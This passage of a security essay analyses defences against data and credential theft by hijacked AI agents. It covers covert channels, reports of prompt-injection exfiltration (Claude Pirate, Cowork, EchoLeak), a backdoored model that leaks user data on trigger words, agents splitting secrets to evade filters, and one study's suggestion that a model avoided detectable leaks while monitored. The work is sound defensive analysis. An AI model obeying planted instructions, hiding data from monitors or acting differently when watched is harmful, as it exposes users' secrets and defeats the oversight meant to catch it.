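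Even if the hardware works perfectly, it doesn't protect weights from code inside the virtual machine. An attestation shows which software the machine started, but it doesn't show whether an attacker has since exploited a bug in it. An attacker who exploits one in the serving program can run code where the weights are already decrypted. The operator can lower this risk by keeping the approved software small and running agents, shells and build tools on other machines. In the example, the agent's machine had the model's disk attached. If the key server never gave that machine the decryption key, the agent could copy only encrypted data.

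Encryption also makes the key as valuable as the data it protects. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, so it can leave in any message, like the cloud key. The egress cap is therefore still useful for encrypted files, even if they look harmless, because a thief who has copied a model's encrypted weights can decrypt them if the key later leaks.

### Short lifetimes and narrow permissions

Most credentials agents hold are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for agent logins, describes the usual kind as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". "Ambient" means the secret is available to anything running in the agent's environment, and "exportable" means it still works after someone copies it elsewhere.

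A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential stays useful. A 15-minute token stolen at a random moment has seven and a half minutes left on average, while a key that the company replaces every 90 days has 45 days left. Even so, an automated thief may need only seconds.

If the agent uses a permanent password to request each token, an attacker can steal the password instead. Newer systems avoid this by having the computing platform confirm the program's identity. *AI Identity* (2026) describes SPIFFE, a standard that gives each program its own verifiable identity. HashiCorp's Vault, a service that stores secrets, now accepts a SPIFFE identity directly, so the agent needs no separate password to log in. This removes a permanent secret from the agent's files, but hostile code running as the agent may still request tokens under the agent's identity.

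Narrow permissions limit what a stolen credential can do. The example's cloud key opened the whole storage account, including the model backup, although the agent may have needed only one folder of logs. Permissions get harder to control when one agent passes work to another, because the second agent often receives the first one's full access. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) presents a service that issues a new token at each handover, which covers only the subtask, expires soon and works only for the agent that receives it. If the company cancels a token, every token derived from it also stops working.

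### Tokens bound to a key or a connection

A bound token works only for a program that also has a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines one version for OAuth, a widely used system for giving programs limited access to online services. The program creates a private key and a matching public key, and the server that issues the token ties it to the public key. With every later request, the program sends a new proof, signed with the private key. The proof covers the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The receiving server refuses the request if the signature or any of these details is wrong.

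*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, RFC 8705) ties an access token to the certificate of the program that uses it. In mutual TLS, both the program and the server present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key. The token carries a hash of the program's certificate, and the server must reject the token if it arrives over a connection that uses a different certificate.

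Mutual TLS protects more of each request than DPoP, whose proof doesn't cover the message body and relies on ordinary TLS to prevent tampering there. But mutual TLS conflicts with TLS inspection, because the inspecting proxy doesn't have the program's private key and the outside server will refuse the token. The company has to exempt that traffic from inspection or let the proxy hold the key. DPoP avoids this conflict because its proof travels inside the request.

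Neither version helps if the private key is in a file next to the token, where an attacker can copy both. *Agent Authenticator* would keep the key in hardware that signs requests but never reveals it. The design borrows from passkeys, the device-based logins that many websites now offer instead of passwords. It uses a separate key for each service, and trusted software, not the agent, identifies the service requesting a login. An injected instruction therefore can't make the agent log in to a fake site with a real site's key.

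Hardware doesn't prevent an attacker from using the key while they control the program. Fett and colleagues state that DPoP can no longer guarantee security if hostile code runs in the program's environment. The code can have the hardware sign proofs, including ones dated in the future for use on another computer. The standard's remedy is a nonce, an unpredictable value that the server supplies and the program must include in its proof, so the attacker can't prepare the proof before the server issues the value. Nonces are optional, and Fett and colleagues advise servers that don't use them to issue only short-lived tokens.

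### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate service that holds the real key. The agent sends a request without a valid credential, and the broker checks the request, adds the key, forwards it and returns the answer. Anthropic's deployment guide for Claude Code recommends running the broker outside the agent's security boundary. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a working version for agent sandboxes, in which a proxy on the host replaces the login header of each matching request and the agent sees only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed". If the agent publishes its entire environment to GitHub, it exposes the placeholder instead of the key.

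Encryption makes the broker harder to build because an ordinary proxy can't insert a key into an encrypted connection. Anthropic suggests either using TLS inspection in the proxy, with the difficulties described earlier, or giving the agent a tool that, for example, accepts Git commands and passes them to an outside service with its own login. The tool needs no decryption, but the company has to write or install one for each service.

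Some products withhold only some credentials from the agent. NVIDIA describes a sandbox, OpenShell, that sends requests to the AI model through a router, which removes any key the agent supplies and adds the real one. If a prompt injection makes the agent read its environment, it will find no usable key for the model. However, OpenShell puts other credentials in the sandbox at startup, so an administrator told that the agent "never sees the API key" would need to check which keys that claim covers.

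The broker's location determines which attackers it can withstand. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit found credentials in shell settings, widely readable configuration files and project folders. The operators moved them into a separate container beside each agent. Code in the agent's container can't read them there, but an attacker with root on the shared host probably could. A broker on another machine would keep the secrets from that attacker, but it would still answer requests that appeared to come from the agent.

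A broker can also narrow what the agent may ask for. The broker in the healthcare design limits the destination, number and size of requests. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) goes further by replacing the secret with permission to perform particular actions. Its broker accepts web requests only if they match a set format, and it runs remote-login commands itself, so the agent never handles the login key. Jin and colleagues built a prototype but only planned tests against prompt injection and tool misuse, so their work does not yet show whether the broker resists either.

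### One folder of logs and four kinds of credential

Suppose the agent needs to read a folder of customer logs in the company's cloud storage. In each case below, the company has limited the agent's access to that folder, and only the kind of credential differs. An attacker starts running code in the sandbox at noon. The company shuts the sandbox down at 13:00 but doesn't cancel any credentials.

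The short-lived tokens last 15 minutes, and a service outside the sandbox renews them. It issues one at 11:55 and then one every 15 minutes, with the last at 12:55. The bound tokens follow the same schedule, and their private key is kept in hardware, where the agent can use it but not read it.

| Credential | What the attacker can copy | Does the copy work on another computer? | When access ends |
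|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The key | Yes | When the company cancels it |
| 15-minute token | Each token as it arrives | Yes | 13:10 |
| Bound 15-minute token | The token, but not the private key | Only with proofs signed in the sandbox | About 13:00 if the server requires fresh nonces, otherwise 13:10 |
| Brokered request | A placeholder | No | 13:00 |

An attacker with the long-lived key can return next month and read logs that don't exist yet, while the 15-minute token works for only ten minutes after the shutdown. Binding the token can remove most of those ten minutes. It also protects against accidental leaks, such as when someone who never had access to the sandbox finds the token in a log file.

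The attacker can read the folder between noon and 13:00 in all four cases, but the route the logs take varies. With the key or an unbound token, the attacker downloads them directly from the storage provider to their own computer, bypassing the company's network controls. With the broker, the logs return to the sandbox and the attacker still has to get them out through the company's proxy, so the allowlist and the egress cap apply. If the broker also allows only 100 files an hour of up to 1 megabyte each, the attacker can read at most 100 megabytes before the shutdown.

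Brokers and bound tokens therefore stop a thief from using an agent's access elsewhere, but an attacker inside the system can still use it there. *Delegation Without Trust* acknowledges that its design makes a stolen token useless to another program but doesn't stop a hijacked agent from doing whatever its own token permits. *AI Identity* makes the same point about OAuth 2.1, which checks that a token is valid and has the right permissions, but not whether injected text led the agent to use those permissions on the wrong target. The equivalent for model weights is an attacker who can't copy the model but can still query it.

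*Agent Authenticator* tries to narrow this gap by having a person approve individual actions. That could work for a few serious actions, such as deleting a backup. It is less promising for reading logs, because an agent may do that hundreds of times a day, too often for anyone to consider each request.

### Transfers recorded now and read later

The case for encryption also depends on stolen data staying unreadable. An encrypted connection begins with a key exchange, in which two computers use public-key mathematics to agree on a shared secret. An eavesdropper can record the whole connection and, if someone later finds a way to break that key exchange, recover the secret and decrypt the recording.

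This risk became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. NIST (2026), which had assessed other recent results from Anthropic, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the change.

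Three days before the companies' announcement, the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, examined which algorithms the agency listed for replacement and which it left out. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most connections without post-quantum key exchange, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. If so, eavesdroppers might be able to read recordings of those connections much sooner than anyone expected. Matishak and Martin note, however, that the agency did not say anyone had broken or weakened the listed algorithms.

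Switching to post-quantum key exchange protects a company's new connections, but not the recordings an eavesdropper already has. A 15-minute token in an old recording is worthless, but a long-lived key is dangerous until the company replaces it, so any key that crossed an older connection is a good candidate for early replacement. Model weights are the worst case. If an eavesdropper recorded a 4-terabyte copy on its way to a new data centre, the company can't recall it, and the egress cap would not have helped because the transfer was legitimate. Encrypting the file before sending it adds a second layer of protection, provided that the file's key didn't travel over a connection with the same weakness.

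## Can inspection recognise data that an attacker has disguised?

An attacker can encrypt data as easily as a company can. If code in the agent's sandbox scrambles the cloud key before sending it, a scanner that looks for 40 characters near the words "access key" will miss it. Defenders of content inspection accept this but argue that scanning still prevents most of the harm, because most leaks are accidents and disguising data takes an attacker time and often makes the theft less reliable. Critics answer that an attacker has to succeed only once, and one who can run code can choose a form that no scanner recognises.

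*Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a security design for AI agents on scientific supercomputers, agrees with the critics. It accepts that DLP works when the content, the protocol or a policy violation reveals the leak. But a hijacked agent may send the data through an encrypted service it is allowed to use. The design therefore supplements DLP by checking whether the agent should have read the file or opened the connection at all.

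### Lampson's confinement problem

The theory behind this dispute goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. An obvious leak is for the program to write a file that the owner can read later, but there are subtler ones. The owner has to see the customer's bill, so the program can encode data in the amount charged. It can also vary how heavily it uses the computer while another program measures the slowdown.

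Lampson divided the channels through which a program can leak data into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill for a service, and covert channels, which were not meant to carry information. An agent's emails and web requests are legitimate channels by this definition, although many later writers also use "covert channel" for data hidden inside a permitted message.

Complete isolation would solve the problem, but few useful programs can run that way. Otherwise the defender has to list and block every channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Adding noise doesn't close a channel, because the sender can repeat and encode the message so that it gets through reliably, if slowly, as long as the program has any measurable effect on the system.

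Lampson proposed letting the customer determine what goes into each channel. For example, if the customer can calculate the bill from a published price list, the program cannot hide data in it. Where this is impractical, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can reliably carry information.

Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow systems unreasonably. His optimism about legitimate channels is more justified for a bill with a few fixed fields than for an agent's free-form English.

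Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, calculated how much noise slows database updates in one case. Fifteen users must all approve an update, and one of them could signal secretly by approving or refusing. The system can hide the signal by making every user refuse at random. If each refuses 10% of the time, an honest update needs about 5 attempts (1/0.9¹⁵), and if each refuses 30% of the time, it needs about 211.

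The US Defense Department's Orange Book, a 1985 standard for secure computers, therefore set thresholds for covert-channel bandwidth instead of requiring that it be zero. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* described more than 100 bits per second as "high", because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered less than one bit per second acceptable in most settings, and called for the ability to audit channels that might exceed one bit every ten seconds. NIST's current catalogue includes a control for identifying covert channels and estimating their maximum bandwidth. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, however, the control is in none of NIST's low, moderate or high baselines, the standard sets that organisations start from when choosing controls.

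### A 320-bit key, one bit at a time

The 40-byte cloud key is 320 bits long. If hostile code can hide one bit in each message the agent is allowed to send, for instance by choosing between two equally natural wordings, it can leak the whole key in 320 messages. At one message a minute, this takes 5 hours and 20 minutes, and every message reads normally. Because the key uses only 64 different characters, the attacker could encode it in 240 bits and finish in four hours.

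The next table compares the key with the 1.8-trillion-parameter model from the discussion of egress caps, compressed to one bit per parameter.

| Rate at which data can leak | 320-bit key | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit every 10 seconds, the Orange Book's audit threshold | 53 minutes | 570,000 years |
| 1 bit per second, its limit for most settings | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 57,000 years |
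| 100 bits per second, its "high" rate | 3.2 seconds | 570 years |
| 10 gigabytes a day, the example egress cap | 0.35 milliseconds | About 22 days |

A limit that protects the model for tens of thousands of years gives up the key in minutes. Moskowitz and Kang had already warned that capacity is a poor measure of safety for short secrets, because it describes the long run. They imagined a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in the first instant and nothing but noise afterwards. Its capacity is

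lim (100 / t) = 0 as the time t grows,

yet anyone with a 100-bit secret has lost it. They proposed a "small message criterion", which states how many bits may leak, in what time and how accurately.

By this criterion, the leak rate multiplied by an expiring credential's lifetime has to stay well below the length of the key. At one bit per second, a 15-minute token could leak 900 bits before it expires, nearly three times its length if it is as long as the cloud key. At one bit every ten seconds, it could leak only 90 bits, which leaves far too many possibilities to guess. The margin has to be wide because a thief who lacks only the last ten bits has 1,024 combinations to try. The worst case is a short secret that never expires, such as a patient's diagnosis.

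### Splitting a secret across requests

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested how often an agent leaks a secret after reading a hostile web page. The eBay researchers used one small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. In each run, a user asked the agent to summarise a page that contained planted instructions to send a secret from the agent's context to an outside server. They counted a leak when a request reached that server, whatever the agent told the user.

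The agent leaked in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%, and in 95% of those its answer to the user looked harmless. It sent nothing in 120 control runs with ordinary pages. A filter that read only the agent's answers would have missed nearly all the leaks, so an outbound scanner has to check the requests the agent's tools make.

In half the runs, the planted text told the agent to split the secret into four pieces and send each in a separate request. By the researchers' measure, the first request contained sensitive data in 26% of these runs, compared with 97% of the others. The agent also had trouble with the longer instructions. It sent something in 185 of the 240 split attacks, compared with 238 of the 240 simple ones. The paper gives no figure for how often all four pieces arrived. These results support the argument that disguising data makes an attack less reliable, but only when a small language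 model has to do the disguising. An ordinary program can split a string without error, so an attacker who already runs code in the sandbox would avoid this problem.

Lan and colleagues also tested several defences against the unsplit attack, with 30 runs of each. A domain allowlist blocked all 30 attempts. No data leaked with a keyword filter or an entropy filter either, but the filters may not be the reason. The agent tried to leak data in every run without a defence, but in only 7 of 30 with the keyword filter and in none with the entropy filter. A filter that checks outgoing requests shouldn't change what the agent attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values while it was being monitored, but they don't explain how it could have known.

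Neither filter was tested against split data, the case that matters most to the critics. The entropy filter would probably have failed, because it ignored values of ten characters or fewer and the pieces in the paper's example had four. Lan and colleagues recommend that filters add up the requests in a session instead of judging each one alone, but they haven't tested this.

The 88% figure isn't an estimate for commercial agents, because the researchers deliberately made the attack easy. They placed the secret directly in the model's context and gave the model few instructions beyond the format for using its tools. Adding a firm warning not to follow instructions from web pages cut the leak rate in the simple attack from 100% to 67%, so most attempts still succeeded.

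### Guardrails that read the wrong traffic

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, studied an agent whose model is itself compromised. In their attack, Back-Reveal, someone trains a hidden behaviour into an open model and offers the model for download as a specialist assistant. When a question contains certain ordinary words from the specialist field, the model looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it out inside what looks like a search request.

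Zhang and Pei built this into three open models with 7 billion to 20 billion parameters. The trigger words worked at least 94% of the time in every configuration. Triggers of two or more words were activated by at most 0.3% of general questions, and the models' scores on a standard chat test fell by less than 1%. A company that tested such a model before adopting it would probably notice nothing unusual.

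The attacker's server also answers the fake search, and its answer can steer the conversation towards details the attacker still lacks. Zhang and Pei tested whether two guardrail products would stop these answers. Answers that openly asked for personal details got through a relevance filter and NeMo Guardrails 40% of the time, and through the relevance filter and LLM Guard 27% of the time. When a specially trained model reworded the requests as neutral statements of fact, the rates rose to 87% and 81%.

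This is good evidence against filters that look for suspicious phrases, but it doesn't show how an outbound scanner would have performed. Both products, as configured, read only the incoming search results, so neither checked the stolen data, which went out in a standard encoding that anyone can decode. A scanner on the outgoing request could have decoded it, although an attacker who expected that scanner would presumably have chosen an encoding that was harder to decode. Zhang and Pei also estimate how much a long conversation would leak, but they calculated those figures from the results above and assumed that the user keeps answering.

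Another approach is to look for signs of encoding in the model's internal activity. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes two detectors that do this. Together they caught 69 of 81 attacks in a set of 126 scenarios that included email, web searches and running code. Most customers of a commercial model can't see its internal activity, so its provider would have to run the detectors. The detectors would miss a malicious software package that encodes and sends data without using the model.

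### Rewriting messages instead of searching them

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a defence that relies much less on recognising the secret. A reference monitor is a checkpoint that every request has to pass and that the program being checked can't alter. Metere's monitor rewrites each outgoing message into a standard form by deleting invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters with the usual ones and putting structured data into a fixed order. Stricter stages even out spacing and punctuation, replace synonyms with one standard word and release messages on a fixed schedule.

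An attacker might use one wording to signal 0 and another to signal 1. If the monitor turns both into the same sentence, it removes the bit without having to detect it. To limit any hidden data that remains, the monitor keeps a ledger that gives each destination an allowance of suspicious bits. The allowance refills over time, and when it runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

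To measure what gets through, Metere wrote 15 programs that hide data in text, images, sound or the timing of messages, with a matching receiver for each. The score is the mutual information between X, the bit that the sender hid, and Y, the bit that the receiver read:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

For random bits, the receiver gets 1 bit of information from each hidden bit when every bit arrives correctly, and 0 when it can do no better than guess. A receiver that is right 75% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions, gets about 0.19 bits from each hidden bit. It would need roughly 1,700 hidden bits to recover the 320-bit key. The noise therefore makes the theft take about five times as long but doesn't prevent it, as expected from Lampson's argument.

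The monitor reduced leakage through text by 60.2% on average in its default mode and by 100% with every stage enforced. By default, it makes only the changes that shouldn't affect a reader, while the other stages just record what they would have done. Four kinds of disguise therefore got through completely. The monitor logged every attempt, but the log helps only if someone acts on it before the thief uses the key.

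The 100% result covers only the text disguises that Metere built, with 20 trials of each in the main text test. Metere designed both the defence and the attacks, so the attacks probably match what the defence handles. One image test simulated a thief who knew about the defence and moved the hidden data to escape it. The default setting stopped this thief, but Metere concedes that moving the data again would get past it.

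Some leakage is unavoidable even in this design. The monitor can't set a picture's overall brightness to a fixed value without ruining the picture, so it rounds the brightness to one of eight levels. An attacker can still hide up to three bits in each picture, enough to carry the key in 107 pictures. An agent can also always signal one bit by sending a message or staying silent. Metere also assumes that the attacker hasn't taken over the machine that runs the monitor.

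### Documents that carry a hidden mark

Defenders can hide data too. Some attackers now use AI services to sort through stolen files. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding identifiers in a company's documents so that an AI service can notice when someone submits a stolen copy. The marked documents act as canaries, which are files whose use sets off an alarm. The service looks for registered identifiers before its model reads the text.

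The researchers tested two versions on 100 documents each. One adds marks to the characters of an existing document. The other generates a decoy document and also hides the mark in the decoy's wording.

| What happened to the text | Marked existing documents recognised | Generated decoys recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and reformatting | 100% | 99% |
| Routine clean-up by software | 100% | 99% |
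| Deliberate removal of hidden characters | 0% | 97% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% |

The system raised no false alarms in 800 checks of unmarked documents. Ordinary scanners rarely do so well, but this system can because it looks for a cryptographic identifier instead of judging what the text means.

Raz and colleagues also staged an attack with ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files for extortion) that used an AI model to plan each step. Without the defence, the attack finished in 177 seconds. In two defended runs, a proxy found a marked document after 63 and 113 seconds and cut off the model before the ransomware had encrypted anything. The researchers ran each set-up only once, and the ransomware did not try to remove marks, so the experiment shows that the parts of the defence work together but not how often they would stop a careful attacker.

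The scheme depends on the AI provider, or a proxy in front of it, running the check. A thief who runs a model on their own computer avoids the check. The alarm comes only after the file has been taken, so canary documents can supplement transfer controls but not replace them. A bare cloud key can't carry such a mark, because the shortest identifier takes 18 bytes and changing the key's characters would break the key.

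Canary documents can also conflict with Metere's approach, because a monitor that deletes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters will erase the marks that Raz and colleagues add to existing documents. A company that uses both would have to check outgoing messages for its own marks before the monitor rewrites the text.

### What the remedies cost legitimate users

Rewriting is easiest to accept for short, plain messages. It is harder for a coding agent, because indentation is part of the program in some languages. Replacing look-alike letters could damage text that mixes Russian and English unless the software treats each script separately. Metere's strongest stage has another AI model rephrase every message, which adds delay and expense and could change the meaning of a contract. The rephrasing model might also obey instructions hidden in the text. If the model is unavailable,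 the message goes out without being rephrased. Metere left this stage out of the benchmark because its output varies.

Zhang and Pei propose flagging long, unreadable strings in outgoing requests and setting quotas for each tool, but they haven't tested either measure. Legitimate software routinely sends such strings as attachments, random identifiers and encrypted backups, so a company would have to exempt many of them or pay people to review the alerts. Each exemption gives the attacker a format to imitate. Metere's ledger has a similar problem because it is designed to overestimate how much data a message could hide, so it also records possible leakage for legitimate attachments.

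Limiting the number and format of messages gives the firmest guarantee. Suppose the agent may report to an outside contractor only by choosing one of eight status codes, at 20 fixed times a day. Counting silence, each time slot has nine possible outcomes, so the agent can leak at most

20 × log₂ 9 ≈ 63 bits a day.

Leaking the 320-bit key would take just over five days. If the company replaces it every day, the thief never gets more than about a fifth of any one key. This restriction is a modern version of Lampson's standardised bill, and it works however clever the encoding is, provided that the agent has no other way to send data out. The drawback is that the contractor learns that a job failed but not why. That may be acceptable for an agent that monitors servers, but a customer-service agent couldn't work under such a rule.

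Keeping inspection mainly to catch accidental leaks costs the least, since many companies already pay for it, and it can still catch undisguised keys like those in Roleke's experiment. Companies would still have to review false alarms, and a day without alerts doesn't show that nothing was stolen.

### A test scored in bits

These studies don't show whether inspection catches most deliberate theft or only a little, because none of them measured how much data independent attackers could get past a working outbound scanner over repeated attempts.

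*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) comes closer in some respects. Its system estimates how much of a credential has leaked over a whole conversation and blocks further output once the total reaches a fixed budget. The researchers tested it on disguises they had kept out of the training data for the detector inside the model, and on 50 artificial 20-turn conversations, each with about six small leaks. They also measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. However, the list of disguises was fixed, so the evaluation doesn't show how the system would perform against a real attacker, who can change disguises in response to the detector.

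A more decisive test would put a new random key in the sandbox for every run, since testers could guess part of a predictable one. The testers would have code execution, a copy of the scanner with its settings, and time to practise. Someone outside the network would then try to reconstruct the key from the traffic that got through. The score would be the number of bits recovered before the key expired, reported with the share of legitimate messages that the scanner delayed, altered or blocked. Repeating the test with the scanner off and every other control unchanged would show how much the scanner contributed beyond the allowlist or message limits.

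The critics would be right about attackers who can run code if practised testers recovered the whole 320-bit key with the scanner on. If the testers recovered only 30 bits and most ordinary work went through unharmed, inspection would be worth including among the defences against deliberate theft.

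## Can an approved service be kept from carrying stolen data?

Supporters of allowlists argue that if an agent can reach only a short, well-kept list of destinations, a thief has nowhere useful to send a stolen key, even a well-disguised one. Critics reply that any workable list still includes destinations a thief can use. A coding agent usually needs a code host such as GitHub, a package registry and the service that runs its AI model, and all three accept data from anyone who opens an account.

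Incidents in 2025 and 2026 support arguments both for and against relying on a list of approved destinations. Malware in a popular AI package sent stolen credentials to a domain that no careful administrator would have approved. In other cases, the data left through an approved service that was working as its owner intended.

### A file uploaded to someone else's account

In October 2025, Anthropic's chatbot Claude could run code in a sandbox whose default network setting was "Package managers only". Security researcher Johann Rehberger found that the setting also allowed access to Anthropic's API, which other programs use to run the company's models. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, his account of the finding, shows how a user could have data stolen by asking Claude to summarize a document. Hidden instructions in the document made Claude save text from the user's last conversation to a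 file and upload it to Anthropic. Because the instructions supplied the attacker's API key, the file went to the attacker's account instead of the user's.

Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, and the attacker could repeat the upload. Sending out the 225-gigabyte compressed model from the discussion of egress caps would take 7,500 uploads, which a volume monitor would have a good chance of detecting.

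Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as out of scope within an hour because it considered the problem a model safety issue. Rehberger blamed the default network setting and proposed letting the sandbox reach only the logged-in user's account. Five days after the report, Anthropic confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the case.

The vulnerability remained when Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same route with a folder of property documents. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to the attacker's account without asking the user to approve anything. The demonstration used Haiku, Anthropic's small model. Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, also leaked customer records in a separate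 test, so a stronger model would not have fixed the vulnerability.

Anthropic later fixed Cowork much as Rehberger had suggested. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine now intercepts traffic to the API and accepts only requests that carry the token issued for that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. The check has to happen on the user's side because a Cowork request looks like any other customer's when it reaches Anthropic's servers. However, hostile code with root access inside the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

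### What a domain name leaves out

The original proxy approved the upload because it checked only the domain, which identifies the service but not the receiving account or the purpose of the request. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" because it permits every function the service offers, including ones the administrator does not know about.

A domain name also doesn't show where the service will send the data next. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security discovered, depended on this. The attacker only had to email the victim, who didn't have to click on anything (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Instructions in the email made Copilot put internal data into the web address of an image, which the victim's browser fetched automatically.

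Microsoft's defences included a classifier meant to catch injected instructions and a filter that removed suspicious links. The last defence was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers searched the SharePoint and Teams domains on that list for a way to send data out. They found a Teams proxy, a service that fetches material from other sites for the browser. The browser contacted only an approved Microsoft address, but the data still reached the attacker's server.

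Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the route worked, but not that any company lost files through it. Willison (2025) wrote that attacks with the same pattern had already appeared in a dozen products.

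### Public repositories as exits

A thief doesn't need a GitHub account to steal data through GitHub, because the victim's own account can publish it. In August 2025 attackers compromised nx, a widely used set of build tools. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that the malicious code searched each developer's machine for tokens and keys, then published them in a new public repository in the developer's GitHub account, where anyone could download them.

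Shai-Hulud, a worm that began spreading through the JavaScript registry npm the following month, sent secrets to an address the attacker controlled and also committed them to a repository under the compromised account, according to MITRE ATT&CK. GitGuardian reports that the outside address soon reached its request limit. Wiz found that the worm also copied private company repositories into public ones, which exposed source code. The first wave was fairly small. GitGuardian's *Shai-Hulud* counted 46 users whose data the worm had published on GitHub.

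When the worm returned in November, it skipped the outside address and published credentials directly on GitHub. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-hulud 2.0 Npm Worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud 2.0* (2025) reports over 33,000 exposed secrets. Publishing to GitHub removed the bottleneck that had held back the first wave, but it can't explain the whole increase in exposed secrets, since the second wave also infected several times as many packages.

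Akamai analysed a later version that contacts the attacker's server first and, if something blocks the connection, creates a repository in the victim's GitHub account and commits the data there. If a company blocks the server but permits GitHub, the data can still leave through GitHub. This version also encrypts the data so that only the attacker can read it. The encryption keeps out other thieves, but it also prevents secret scanners from recognising the contents and the victim from using the published files to work out which keys to replace.

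### Build logs as exits

Hostile code can sometimes get data out without opening a connection of its own. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running builds, assembles each job from reusable components called actions and logs what the job prints. In March 2025 an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, an action used in more than 23,000 repositories, so that it read secrets from the build machine's memory and printed them in the log. Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, found no evidence that the code had sent the secrets to any remote address. In public repositories, GitHub itself posted them with the rest of the log, where anyone could read them.

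The attack seems to have started with a single target. Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) traced it to an attempt on agentkit, a project for AI agents run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The attacker obtained a token with write access to agentkit less than two hours before launching the wider attack. Coinbase removed the affected build job, and the attacker could not use its secrets or publish packages.

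GitHub took the altered action offline about 22 hours after the attack began and restored a clean version eight hours later. Affected projects still had to replace their exposed secrets and delete the logs. Sharma also recommends pinning, or referring to an action by the hash of an exact version of its code. The attacker had moved the version labels to the malicious code, so jobs that used a label ran it automatically. A job pinned to an earlier hash would have kept running the old code.

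Logs can also leak secrets without an attacker. LiteLLM, which makes an open-source gateway between companies' programs and AI providers, reported such a fault in March 2026. Some customers add their own guardrails, which check what goes to and from a model. If a guardrail returned the whole request, the gateway could log any API keys in it in plain text and pass them on to monitoring systems. Many companies buy monitoring from an outside supplier, so the logs become another approved transfer. A rule that protects the agent's web traffic but exempts its logs would miss secrets leaked this way.

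### What a strict allowlist would have stopped

The best evidence for allowlists also comes from LiteLLM. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of its software on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner. Willison (2026) cites a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes and notes that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM had not pinned it to a safe version.

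The malicious code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), it encrypted them and sent them to a domain containing LiteLLM's name that didn't belong to the company. Encryption would have hidden the secrets from a content scanner. A rule allowing traffic only to listed domains would have blocked the transfer, and such a list is practical because a gateway usually needs to reach only its database, a few model providers and some internal systems. The rule would have to refuse unlisted domains automatically, since an administrator asked for approval might well accept a domain containing the product's name.

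In October LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the stolen data again went out encrypted to a domain containing the product's name. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads and says the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials within four and a half hours of the upload.

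A strict allowlist on the users' machines would have blocked this transfer too, though users would still have had to remove the backdoor that the release installed. Allowlists are less help against the leak that began the October attack, because it went through GitHub, which LiteLLM's developers had to be able to use. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a master key for an internal tool for running AI agents, which someone had committed to a public repository in May. LiteLLM noticed the mistake and removed the file but left the key valid.

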